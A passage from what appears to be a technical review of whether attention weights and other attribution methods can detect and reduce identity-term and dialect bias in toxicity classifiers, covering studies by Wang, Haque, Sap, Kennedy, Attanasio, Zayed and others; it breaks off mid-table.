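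Occlusion also did well on tweets labelled for sentiment and on two generative models not aligned with human values. In another test, the researchers measured reliance on pronouns alone, such as "he" and "her", but computed fairness with the full list of 222 words per gender. The correlations hardly changed, which is reassuring for auditors, because their word lists are never complete. Gender is a favourable case, though, since pronouns are common in comments about men and women, and no such small set of words covers a religion.

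Qwen3-4B, a generative model, did poorly at identifying its own biased predictions when asked directly. It answered that it was biased for only 86 of its 4,000 predictions on race, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the others, at 0.065 points against 2.59. It did better when asked to list the five words that had influenced it most. Predictions for which it listed an identity term had an average unfairness of 3.55 points, and the rest averaged 1.49. Sorting the predictions by the length of the identity term's gradient and splitting them in half produced a much larger gap, with averages of 5.02 and 0.09.

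### Why an unfaithful method can detect bias

Across the fifteen methods tested on BERT, comprehensiveness and fairness correlation are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.04. Raw attention has a comprehensiveness of 4.50 and occlusion 13.16, so masking the words with the most attention affects the prediction much less than masking the words that occlusion ranks highest. Yet both have a fairness correlation of 0.62. DecompX, which traces each input token's share of the final vector through all the layers, has the best comprehensiveness, 16.08, but a fairness correlation of only 0.40.

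Wang and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests use the scores of all the words in a text, whereas the fairness correlation uses only the score of the identity term. A method may rank "the", "idiot" and "neighbour" badly and still give "black" a higher score in the comments where that word matters more.

Comparing comments about the same group, as the fairness correlation does, probably helps attention in particular, because these comments mostly contain the same few identity terms. Attention weights can mislead because words differ in their value vectors. But if "black" has a similar value vector in two comments and receives 0.12 of the attention in one and 0.03 in the other, it contributes about four times as much to [CLS] in the first. The differences between words that distort the ranking within a text are therefore largely removed, though not entirely, because context changes a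 word's vector as it passes through the layers.

The researchers' other explanation for the mean-based methods' poor results is that these methods have to get the direction of a word's influence right, which is difficult. Attention and vector lengths have no sign, and neither does individual unfairness. The missing sign can make an attention map misleading about what a word does to the score, but it doesn't matter when the only question is whether a swap would change the prediction.

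Occlusion shows the effect of the sign most clearly, because its two versions differ only in sign. In BERT, taking absolute values raised the fairness correlation from 0.62 to 0.66 but cut comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79. Absolute values place words that count against the prediction near the top of the ranking. Masking those words raises the model's confidence, which offsets the drop from masking the others. In Qwen3-4B, however, taking absolute values slightly raised comprehensiveness, so this explanation can't be complete.

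The two measures also change the text differently, since comprehensiveness masks words and individual unfairness swaps them. A classifier can depend on a word's presence without treating the groups differently.

Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody should choose a method for detecting bias by its faithfulness scores, and the BERT figures support this. For Qwen3-4B, however, the rank correlation with fairness correlation is about 0.56 for comprehensiveness and 0.20 for their other measure of faithfulness, which keeps only the top-ranked words. Both figures are imprecise because many of the methods are close variants of each other. Faithfulness may be a weak guide in some models, but it can't replace directly testing how well a method detects bias.

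Comment length could also produce part of attention's 0.62, even if attention contained no information about bias. Attention weights add up to 1, so any word tends to get a larger share in a short comment. Swapping one word probably also changes the prediction more in a short comment, because there is less other evidence. To test this, a replication should include 1 divided by the number of tokens as a baseline alongside the sixteen methods.

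A similar objection applies to gradients. If a model's probability is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the input hardly move it, and a swap hardly moves it either. The gradient's length may therefore identify uncertain predictions in general, not biased ones in particular, which would help explain why unfairness was so low in half of Qwen3-4B's predictions. To be useful, the gradient's length would have to identify biased predictions better than the probability's distance from 0.5 does.

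### What the correlation means for a single text

The correlation of 0.62 between attention scores and unfairness is high for this kind of research, but a straight line through the attention scores accounts for only 38% of the variation in unfairness (0.62 squared). Using attention to predict the unfairness of individual comments gives a typical error only about 22% smaller than guessing the average every time.

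The next table converts the correlations into numbers of comments to make them easier to judge. The conversion assumes that attribution scores and unfairness both follow a normal distribution.

| Method and model | Correlation | Share of variation explained | Pairs of comments ranked correctly | Share of the top tenth by score that is also in the top tenth by unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute occlusion, BERT | 0.66 | 44% | 73% | 44% |
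| Attention, BERT | 0.62 | 38% | 71% | 41% |
| Gradient length, Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 10% | 60% | 23% |
| Attention, Qwen3-4B | 0.14 | 2% | 54% | 15% |
| No relationship | 0 | 0% | 50% | 10% |

*Calculated from the correlations of Wang and colleagues under the assumption of normal distributions.*

By this estimate, a moderator who checks the tenth of comments with the most attention on the identity term will find four times as many of the most unfair predictions as in a random tenth. But about 59% of the comments checked will not have one of the most unfair predictions, and the moderator will miss the same share of those predictions.

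The table is only a rough guide because real unfairness scores are far from normally distributed, with most near zero and a few large. It can be too pessimistic, since a method can be good at ruling out comments without being able to predict how unfair the remaining ones are. For example, gradient length in Qwen3-4B has a correlation of just 0.32, but when the predictions were split by gradient length, the lower half had an average unfairness of only 0.09 points.

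No attention value can establish whether the prediction for a single comment is biased. Suppose BERT calls a comment toxic and "Muslim" receives 0.20 of the attention, more than in most comments about Muslims with the same prediction. Unfairness is then somewhat more likely than usual, but the prediction may still stay the same if "Christian" replaces "Muslim". The correlation also provides no threshold, such as 0.15, above which attention would indicate bias, because the average and slope can differ for each pair of class and group.

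### How people read attention displays

Auditors often look at highlighted texts instead of computing correlations. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works in a small study with six annotators and 48 comments about race. BERT had classified half of the comments and Qwen3-4B the other half, all correctly. The annotators first judged a comment's toxicity themselves, then saw three explanations of the model's prediction, either all with signs or all without. They rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable each explanation was and how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias.

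| Explanation | Correlation of perceived bias with individual unfairness | Average interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute occlusion | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input × gradient, length | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Input × gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

*Results of the human study by Wang and colleagues.*

Attention was the least interpretable of the six explanation methods but nearly the best at helping people recognise biased predictions. The gradient lengths, which were the most interpretable, helped very little. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without signs were more useful because they were less noisy. Removing the signs from the occlusion values raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.43, which supports their view.

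The correlation for attention dropped from 0.40 to 0.14 when only explanations that annotators rated at least 3 for interpretability were included. Annotators were thus worse at judging bias from attention when they thought they understood the display. This fits the general worry that plausible explanations can mislead people, but the pattern did not hold for ordinary occlusion, where the correlation rose to 0.40 in the same comparison.

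These numbers are too uncertain to rank the methods. With 48 independent comments, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.62, which includes the results for three of the other five explanations. The annotators had also read the comments, and might have guessed from the wording alone where a model would be biased. The low correlations for the gradient displays suggest that the wording alone didn't help them much, but only a comparison with annotators who saw no explanation could confirm this.

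The appearance of a display also affects how people judge it. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort research articles by study design, such as randomized trial or systematic review. Each expert labelled 200 articles with the help of XLNet, a transformer that did this task very well (F1 of 0.97). The researchers averaged the last layer's attention over all heads and showed the resulting weights as background colour, text darkness or bars under the words. They also included a version without highlights.

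The experts did not find the highlights very helpful. The highlights received average ratings of about 1.6 to 2.6 out of 5 in most comparisons, while the model's predicted probability scored above 4 for every type of article. For systematic reviews, background colour received 2.58 and bars 1.75, although readers can compare the lengths of bars more precisely than shades of colour. Colour also required the least mental effort. The experts were least frustrated and rated their own performance highest without highlights, perhaps because that version looked like the website they already used.

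Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful people found the highlights, not whether the highlights were correct, and their model was so accurate that there were few errors to find. They did not study bias, and they had only five participants. Their results do show that people can find the same kind of weights more or less useful depending on how they are displayed. A reader may be more convinced by the word "Muslim" highlighted in bright red than by a bar showing the same weight, so auditors should report the number alongside any picture.

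### Using attention to choose comments for checking

Within one BERT-type classifier, attention to the identity term is a reasonable way to decide which comments to test first, but it is worth using only if it saves work. Attention and swapping identity terms both require a list of those terms, and each swap takes only one more run of the model. An auditor with one alternative term per comment should swap the term in every comment. With fifty alternative terms, 10,000 comments would need 500,000 extra runs, while the attention weights come with the original prediction.

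The ranking should use a separate list for each group and predicted class, as in the experiment. Before relying on it, the auditor should run the swaps on a few hundred random comments and compute the correlation for the model being audited, using the same layers and heads as the final ranking. This check is essential for generative models, because the results for Qwen3-4B give no reason to expect attention to work. For those models, gradient length or occlusion is a better first choice. The check also matters when comparing classifiers, because Wang and colleagues found that attribution scores did not reliably identify the fairest of several models.

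The auditor should also test a random sample of comments from lower on the list, to estimate how many unfair predictions are outside the top 1,000. Suppose that swaps change the score by more than 0.20 in 120 of the 1,000 comments with the most attention, and in 15 of 500 random comments from the other 9,000. The rates are 12% and 3%, so unfair predictions are more common at the top of the list. But 3% of 9,000 is 270, so the top 1,000 comments include only 120 of about 390 unfair predictions.

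## Biases that a search for single words misses

An audit that checks attention on identity terms, or swaps those terms, can find only the unfairness they cause by themselves. A classifier can also treat a group unfairly in comments that contain no identity term, or only when such a term appears with certain other words. In these cases the attention map may show little weight on "Muslim" or "Black" even though the model is biased.

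### Proxy words

A proxy is a word that does not name a group but often appears in text about one, as "quran" does in text about Muslims. A model trained to ignore "Muslim" can get much the same information from "quran". *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* (Haque, Xu and Yuan, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran". A hypothetical model no longer reacts to "Muslim" but still classifies the sentence as hateful because it attends to "quran". A better model would attend to "not" and "always".

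The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed Findings of NAACL 2024, a volume from a computational linguistics conference, but the numbers below come from the anonymous draft submitted for review. The experiments concern gender, and the sentence about the Quran is only an illustration.

Haque and colleagues look for proxies without a word list. They fine-tune one BERT model for the task itself, such as detecting toxicity, and a second one, the helper, to guess the gender associated with the same text. The words that the helper attends to most should be the ones that reveal gender. For each text they take the top k% of words by attention in both models and compute the overlap:

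J = (words in both sets) / (words in either set)

They repeat this for many values of k and plot J against k. The area under the curve is 1 if the two models rank the words identically. A large area is supposed to mean that the main model relies on gendered context.

They tried this on 21,000 Jigsaw comments about men or women and on 33,600 Amazon book reviews, inferring each reviewer's gender from their name. Most of the reviews contain no word that reveals the reviewer's gender. The outcome gap in the table is the difference between the genders in the rate of toxic predictions for the comments, or positive predictions for the reviews.

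| Model | Jigsaw: accuracy | Jigsaw: outcome gap | Jigsaw: overlap area | Amazon: accuracy | Amazon: outcome gap | Amazon: overlap area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.843 | 0.192 | 0.740 | 0.936 | 0.194 | 0.775 |
| Resampled training data | 0.848 | 0.163 | 0.747 | 0.929 | 0.184 | 0.768 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.792 | 0.030 | 0.712 | 0.762 | 0.074 | 0.727 |
| Adversarial debiasing and overlap penalty | 0.761 | 0.033 | 0.590 | 0.724 | 0.082 | 0.554 |

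*Results from the draft by Haque and colleagues.*

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to infer gender from the model's predictions, and trains the model to prevent this. On Jigsaw, this nearly removed the outcome gap but barely changed the overlap area. Haque and colleagues conclude that a model's predictions can look fair even when the model still relies on gendered context.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the overlap area is computed from attention weights and so can't show which words drive the predictions. Both models also start from the same pretrained BERT and probably share its attention sinks, which would raise the overlap whatever the helper had learned. A second helper, trained to predict something irrelevant such as the day of posting, would show how much of the 0.740 has to do with gender. Haque and colleagues take an area near 0.5 to mean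 that there is no indirect bias, but two unrelated rankings would give only about 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.39.

The draft's formula for word scores must also contain a mistake. It adds up the attention each word gives, which is always 1 per head, so every word would score 144 in standard BERT. Presumably the researchers added up the attention each word receives.

The outcome gap measures demographic parity, a poor standard here because the true labels in both datasets differ by about 20 points between the genders. That difference may be why accuracy fell so far when adversarial training removed the gap.

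One of their examples shows the problem of missing identity terms more directly. They had ChatGPT write a comment that belittles women in industry without mentioning women. Three of the four models missed the insult and attended heavily to "men". The comment contains no word for women that an auditor could look up in the attention map or swap. This is a single example written for the purpose, but real abuse can also leave its target unnamed.

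A helper model is still a good source of candidate words if someone then tests them. Suppose it suggests "quran", and the classifier gives "She left her quran on the bus" a score of 0.47 but the same sentence with "bible" only 0.06. The 0.41 difference shows that the proxy affects the score, regardless of how much attention it receives.

### Dialect

Besides identity-term bias, which concerns comments about a group, classifiers can be biased against comments by members of a group because of the way those people write. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. It differs from other American English in vocabulary, spelling and grammar. A comment in AAE need not mention race, so an auditor who searches for attention on the word "Black" may have nothing to measure.

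Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced this bias to the training data. They estimated the dialect of tweets using a model of which words are typical of AAE, built from 60 million tweets and US census data. In a widely used dataset of 24,783 tweets, the estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". They trained a recurrent network with attention on these tweets. Among test tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the network labelled 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. On a second dataset, the rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

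The result doesn't depend entirely on the dialect estimate. Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifier assigned "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

Some of the error comes from the annotators. When Sap and colleagues told crowd workers the likely dialect of a tweet, the average rating of AAE tweets as offensive to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites a later finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Unfair labels also distort the error rates, because a classifier that repeats an annotator's mistake counts as correct. The true false positive rate for AAE may therefore be higher than 46.3%.

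The bias appears across datasets and years. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the bias in all of them. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, still found it in most of the tools they tested, including Perspective.

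Single words do account for part of this bias. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, a score of 95%. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022) found that swear words affect how classifiers treat AAE. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed this, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words. None of these words would be on a list of identity terms. An attention map might well highlight "ass", and an auditor might accept that as a good reason for the high score, since swearing often accompanies abuse.

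Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tested whether adversarial training can remove the bias from a transformer. Their report went online in 2025 but dates from December 2020, so it provides no evidence about newer models. Both techniques they used train a second classifier to recognise the dialect from RoBERTa's internal vectors, and train RoBERTa to make that classifier fail. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had introduced one of the techniques and reported far fewer false positives for AAE with little loss in performance.

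| Training data | Technique | False "abusive": AAE | False "abusive": white-aligned | False "hateful": AAE | False "hateful": white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label mix | None | 8.9% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Original label mix | Alternating training | 8.7% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Original label mix | Gradient negation | 8.9% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Same mix for both dialects | None | 10.7% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
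| Same mix for both dialects | Alternating training | 8.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Same mix for both dialects | Gradient negation | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

*False positive rates from Iftimie and Zinn.*

With the original mix of labels, in which AAE tweets were more often labelled abusive, neither technique had much effect. When Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same proportions of each label, the gap in false "abusive" labels narrowed from 5.8 points to 3.9 with one technique and 2.7 with the other. But false "hateful" labels for AAE more than doubled, so some errors may have moved from one label to the other. The share of normal tweets that the model classified as normal is a clearer measure. It was 19.9 points lower for AAE before debiasing and 13.5 or 15.0 points lower afterwards, depending on the technique. The gap shrank partly because the model did worse on white-aligned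 English.

### Identity terms and the sentiment around them

Even when a comment contains an identity term, the term's effect may depend on the rest of the sentence. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a public RoBERTa-based classifier uses sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, in the same way for every group. The classifier's developer had trained it on 1.8 million Civil Comments with an objective that rewards low identity-term bias.

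They selected 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and put them into the template "They are ⟨adjective⟩". The model turned each sentence into a [CLS] vector. The average of 50 such vectors from one level gave a direction v that stands for that level of sentiment. For a random tweet x with [CLS] vector r, they computed

S(x) = ∇h(r) · v

where h is the classifier's score for a label, before its conversion to a probability. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the direction v raises the score. They did this for 1,000 tweets and 100 versions of v and recorded the average share of tweets with a positive S(x).

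For the label "toxicity", this share was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the rest, as one would hope. The researchers then replaced "They" with the name of a group. For women the pattern stayed roughly the same. For gay people, Black people and Muslims the share remained high even with very positive adjectives, so a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" tends to make a text look more toxic. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives no longer had an effect.

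The measure records how often the score rises but not by how much, and the study covers only one sentence pattern. Invented scores can show what such a pattern would mean for an audit.

| Subject | "… are wonderful" | "… are terrible" | Effect of the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Muslims | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Disabled people | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Replacing "These people" with "Muslims" raises the compliment's score by 0.53 but the insult's by only 0.10. Replacing it with "Disabled people" leaves the compliment's score unchanged and lowers the insult's by 0.55. No single number for "Muslims" or "disabled" describes the word's effect in both sentences. An auditor who swaps group names only in harmless sentences would miss that the classifier lets through abuse of disabled people.

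Scoring each word in a single text doesn't solve the problem. In "Disabled people are terrible", replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" changes the score by only 0.03, so the adjective seems unimportant. It has so little effect only because of the word "disabled", which an auditor can discover only by changing both words. An attention map wouldn't even show that "disabled" lowers the score. Nejadgholi and colleagues add that methods such as LIME can't score sentiment at all, because sentiment is not one of the inputs and many different words express it.

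The interaction is the difference between two differences. It is 0.15 − 0.58 = −0.43 for Muslims and 0.03 − 0.58 = −0.55 for disabled people. In both cases the adjective matters less than it should, but one group suffers false accusations and the other unflagged abuse. The auditor therefore needs all the scores as well as the interaction.

### Incomplete word lists

A word list can also fail by leaving out words. The effect of these omissions seems to vary a lot. Attanasio and colleagues tested this using Kennedy and colleagues' debiasing method, which penalises a model during training for relying on listed identity terms. They removed "woman" and "women" from the list, trained BERT to detect misogyny in English tweets, and measured the subgroup AUC on template sentences about women.

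| Training | Subgroup AUC | F1 for hateful tweets, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without debiasing | 70.97% | 70.21% |
| Debiasing with the full list | 78.11% | 60.47% |
| Debiasing without "woman" and "women" | 68.58% | 43.65% |

*Results of Attanasio and colleagues, averaged over ten training runs.*

Without the two words, the subgroup AUC was lower than with no debiasing, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Attanasio and colleagues report a standard deviation of 37% between runs for this method, apparently on the other two AUCs. If the subgroup AUC varies as much, an average of ten runs is uncertain by around 10 points, which is about the size of the drop.

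Wang and colleagues, by contrast, detected bias almost as well after they cut their list of gender words to pronouns. When they also used only the pronouns for debiasing, the classifier was slightly less fair than with the full list but kept more of its accuracy.

Removing "woman" and "women" from Kennedy and colleagues' list took out its only general words for women, so the shortened list covered religion, race and sexuality even though the dataset was about misogyny. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, kept pronouns that still referred to the two groups under study. A model that learns not to rely on "she" may also rely less on "girl", but there is no reason to expect the same effect from a penalty on "Muslim".

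Gaps in a word list also do less harm in detection than in training. A missing word leaves the auditor without a score for some comments but doesn't change the classifier, whereas a gap in a training list can push the model towards words that aren't penalized. Gaps also mattered less for Wang and colleagues because their BERT classifier showed little gender bias to begin with. The share of comments about each group that contain at least one listed word is therefore a better guide to a list's quality than the number of words on it.

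A complete list would still not make low attention reassuring, because models can rely on gender words while showing little attention to them.

### Checks that need no word list

Error rates by group don't depend on which words a comment contains. For comments about a group, people can label the groups mentioned, as the crowd workers of Borkan and colleagues did. For comments by a group, the auditor needs either authors' self-reported identities or an estimate of the dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues and either assigns each tweet its most probable dialect or uses the probabilities directly. These estimates are weak evidence of any one author's race. In the tweets with self-reported race, the estimated probability of AAE correlated at only 0.21 with being African American.

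Such comparisons need large samples. With 400 harmless tweets per dialect and false positive rates of 8.9% and 4.5%, the gap of 4.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 7.9. The comparisons also need accurate labels, so people who know the dialect should review at least the comments that the classifier flagged.

An auditor can swap whole phrases without needing toxicity labels. Someone who knows both dialects rewrites a comment from one into the other without changing its meaning, and the auditor compares the scores, as in the two sentences about seeing him yesterday. Partial rewrites show where the difference comes from. If "He be workin late" scores 0.34, "He be working late" 0.22 and "He usually works late" 0.05, the change in spelling accounts for 0.12 of the difference and the change in grammar for 0.17. Making the changes in the other order might give different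 shares, because spelling and grammar can interact, as identity and sentiment do.

The same method works for proxies and for groups that a comment describes without naming. An auditor can replace "prays at the mosque on Fridays" with "goes to church on Sundays", or "two men who got married" with "a man and a woman who got married". Testing friendly, neutral and hostile versions of each pair helps catch a bias that appears only in insults.

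## Debiasing methods that act on attention

If a classifier is biased because it attends too much to identity terms, changing its attention should make it fairer. The researchers who have tried this mostly wanted a better classifier, but their results also help test whether this attention causes the bias. This evidence is stronger than a correlation between attention and bias, because the researchers changed the attention and then measured the predictions. It is weaker than evidence from activation patching, because most of these methods retrain the whole model. Retraining changes the value vectors and the output layer as well as the attention weights, and any of these changes may have caused the improvement.

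### Spreading attention during training

Entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), the method of Attanasio and colleagues, penalizes narrow attention during training. For each layer l, it averages the attention entropy of all tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP], to get Hₗ. Training then minimizes

L = L_C − α Σₗ Hₗ

where L_C is the ordinary classification loss and α sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in the experiments). The loss falls as entropy rises, so training pushes every token to spread its attention more widely. The method needs no list of identity terms.

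The penalty acts on the attention a word gives, but it can also limit the attention a word receives. If every token in a ten-token text spreads its attention evenly, each word receives only 0.10 from each token.

| Training data | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | F1, toxic templates | F1, harmless templates | F1, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | 70.97 → 80.08 | 66.62 → 75.18 | 64.61 → 70.58 | 51.8 → 54.6 | 70.21 → 70.83 |
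| Italian misogyny | 47.30 → 48.59 | 47.54 → 48.65 | 61.17 → 62.71 | 18.3 → 18.6 | 83.56 → 84.68 |
| Many target groups | 69.38 → 74.31 | 67.12 → 71.25 | 39.65 → 67.45 | 60.8 → 12.7 | 70.14 → 91.88 |

*Results of Attanasio and colleagues for BERT without and with EAR, in percent, averaged over ten runs. The F1 for harmless templates is calculated from their weighted F1. The last column refers to ordinary test tweets, the others to templates.*

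With EAR, the subgroup AUC rose by nine points on the English data and by five on the data about many groups. On the Italian data it stayed below 50%, the level of chance.

The F1 scores, which unlike the AUCs depend on the classification threshold, are less encouraging. At the threshold used, the classifier for many groups wrongly flagged harmless sentences like "As a Muslim woman, I agree" far more often after EAR. If the averages described a single model, it would have flagged about 26% of the harmless templates before EAR and 93% afterwards, while the share of toxic templates it missed would have fallen from 69% to 2%. A higher threshold might recover much of the loss on harmless sentences. The classifier's F1 on ordinary tweets is high, but 88% of those tweets are hateful, so calling every one of them hateful would score about 94%. The same calculation on the templates suggests that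 the English classifier flagged just over half of the harmless ones both before and after EAR, and improved mainly by missing fewer toxic ones.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty, because the EAR models and ordinary BERT differed in training length too. Attanasio and colleagues trained the EAR models for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), which they chose by searching over 25 combinations of α and training length. They stopped training ordinary BERT once its validation loss had not improved for five epochs.

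The second softmax in the printed entropy formula makes this difference hard to ignore. With that formula, the entropy of a ten-token text can vary by only 0.074 nats. Over twelve layers, the penalty can change the loss by at most

12 × 0.01 × 0.074 ≈ 0.009

For comparison, a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has a classification loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A small penalty may still matter late in training, when the classification loss is close to zero, and the ordinary entropy formula would make it about thirty times as strong. Wider attention may not account for the whole improvement, and training BERT for the same 20 epochs without the penalty would test this.

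### Penalizing a word's influence

The method of Kennedy and colleagues is a useful comparison because it leaves the attention weights alone and penalizes the influence of identity terms on the prediction. Its loss is

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the classification loss, φ(w) is the importance of word w, and the sum covers all the words in the text that are on a list of 25 terms. Squaring the importance pushes it towards zero whether the word raises or lowers the score.

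Kennedy and colleagues tried two ways to compute φ. One is plain occlusion, and the other is sampling and occlusion (SOC). SOC uses a language model to replace the neighbouring words many times, masks the group word in each version, and averages the changes in the score. In a sentence such as "Deport every Muslim", the group word is part of the threat's meaning, but plain occlusion still penalizes the model for using it. SOC penalizes the average effect of "Muslim" across many contexts, so the model can still learn that this combination of words is hateful.

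| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | *New York Times* articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Listed words deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

*Results of Kennedy and colleagues on posts from Gab, in percent, averaged over ten runs.*

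The stronger SOC penalty cut the share of news articles that BERT wrongly flagged from 22% to 10%. F1 on the Gab posts fell by about one point, less than the typical difference between runs. The penalty prevented false flags as well as deleting the listed words did, and it avoided the drop in recall that deletion caused. When BERT was trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the share of articles wrongly flagged fell less, from 7.7% to 4.6%, because BERT had flagged few articles to begin with.

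The penalty also made the model rely more on other words. In a ranking of all words by importance, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose by several hundred. "Mosques", which was not on the list of penalized words, fell by only 260 places, so it may have remained a proxy.

The method did not transfer well to every dataset. When Attanasio and colleagues applied it to their data about many groups, the subgroup AUC fell from 69% to 56%. They kept the original settings, which may not have suited the new data.

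Kennedy and colleagues reduced false positives with a penalty that doesn't contain attention weights. Training may have lowered the attention to "Muslim", changed its value vector, or both. Reducing a word's influence can therefore reduce bias whether or not excess attention caused that influence.

### Rescaling attention after training

A cleaner intervention changes the attention of a finished model and leaves everything it has learned in place. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, do this with a method they call entropy-based attention temperature scaling (EAT). They multiply the matching scores in every head and layer by a constant β before softmax:

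softmax(β QKᵀ/√d) V

In the sentence "As a Muslim woman, I agree", the attention scores after division by √d were 2 for "Muslim", 1 for "woman" and 0 for "agree".

| β | "Muslim" | "woman" | "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Values of β below 1 even out the attention weights, and values above 1 sharpen them. In the first layer, any positive β leaves the ranking of words by weight unchanged. The ranking can change in later layers because their inputs have changed.

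Zayed and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on sexist tweets, Wikipedia comments and Jigsaw comments. They tried values of β from 0 to 10 and kept the fairest one that lowered the AUC on validation data by less than 3%. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which is 1 minus the difference between the shares of template sentences flagged before and after swapping the gender words. They also tested EAR and counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training texts with swapped gender words.

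| Data | Model | Fairest β | EAT | EAR | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | +1.87 | −3.30 | +1.83 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | +0.94 | −0.19 | +1.96 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.3 | +2.72 | −1.46 | +0.79 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 9 | +2.32 | +0.27 | +1.12 |
| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.4 | +2.28 | −0.08 | +2.22 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 | +0.60 | −0.41 | +1.24 |

*Change in demographic parity, in percent, from Zayed and colleagues. Positive values mean a fairer model.*

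The fairest setting widened attention (β below 1) in four of the six cases and narrowed it (β above 1) in the other two, both with RoBERTa, so narrow attention cannot always be the cause of bias. Zayed and colleagues repeated the search on models that they had already debiased in other ways, for a total of 36 cases. For BERT, the best β was below 1 in all 18. For RoBERTa, it was above 1 in 11 cases, below 1 in six, and exactly 1 in one. Whether widening or narrowing attention is fairer thus depends heavily on the model, even though BERT and RoBERTa share the same basic design.

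The results for EAR are more puzzling. Widening BERT's attention after training made the model fairer on all three datasets, but widening it during training did not help on any. One possible reason is that the rest of the network can compensate during training but not afterward. If a penalty cuts the weight on "girl" from 0.60 to 0.30 during training, the model can learn a value vector twice as long, so that the word contributes as much as before.

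Chance may also have played a part, since the −3.30% for EAR on Twitter had a standard deviation of 2.68 over five runs. The search for EAR's α included values as low as one millionth, which leave training practically unchanged, so a well-tuned EAR model should never do much worse than an ordinary one. These results are therefore better evidence that EAR has no reliable benefit than that it does harm.

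When EAT's β was set to 0, the models attended equally to all tokens, and their parity rose while their performance fell. A classifier that can hardly tell texts apart will also treat men and women alike. The limit on lost AUC rules out this extreme case, but the same effect may explain part of the gain at moderate settings. When Zayed and colleagues measured parity separately for toxic and harmless templates, rescaling failed to improve it for the harmless ones on the Jigsaw data. The method therefore had little effect there on unequal false positive rates, which are the usual reason for blaming attention.

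### How narrower attention might reduce bias

Zayed and colleagues attribute the mixed direction of the effect to which words the model focuses on when its attention is narrow. Widening attention dilutes stereotyped words if the model was focusing on them, but may bring them in if it was focusing on other words.

Attention sinks suggest another explanation, which nobody seems to have tested. In the invented sentence about the Muslim neighbour, [CLS] gave 0.60 of its attention to [SEP], 0.15 to "Muslim" and 0.25 to the other seven words. We can assume that those seven words share the 0.25 equally. Multiplying the matching scores by β has the same effect as raising each weight to the power β and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

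| β | [SEP] | "Muslim" | Other seven words |
|---|---|---|---|
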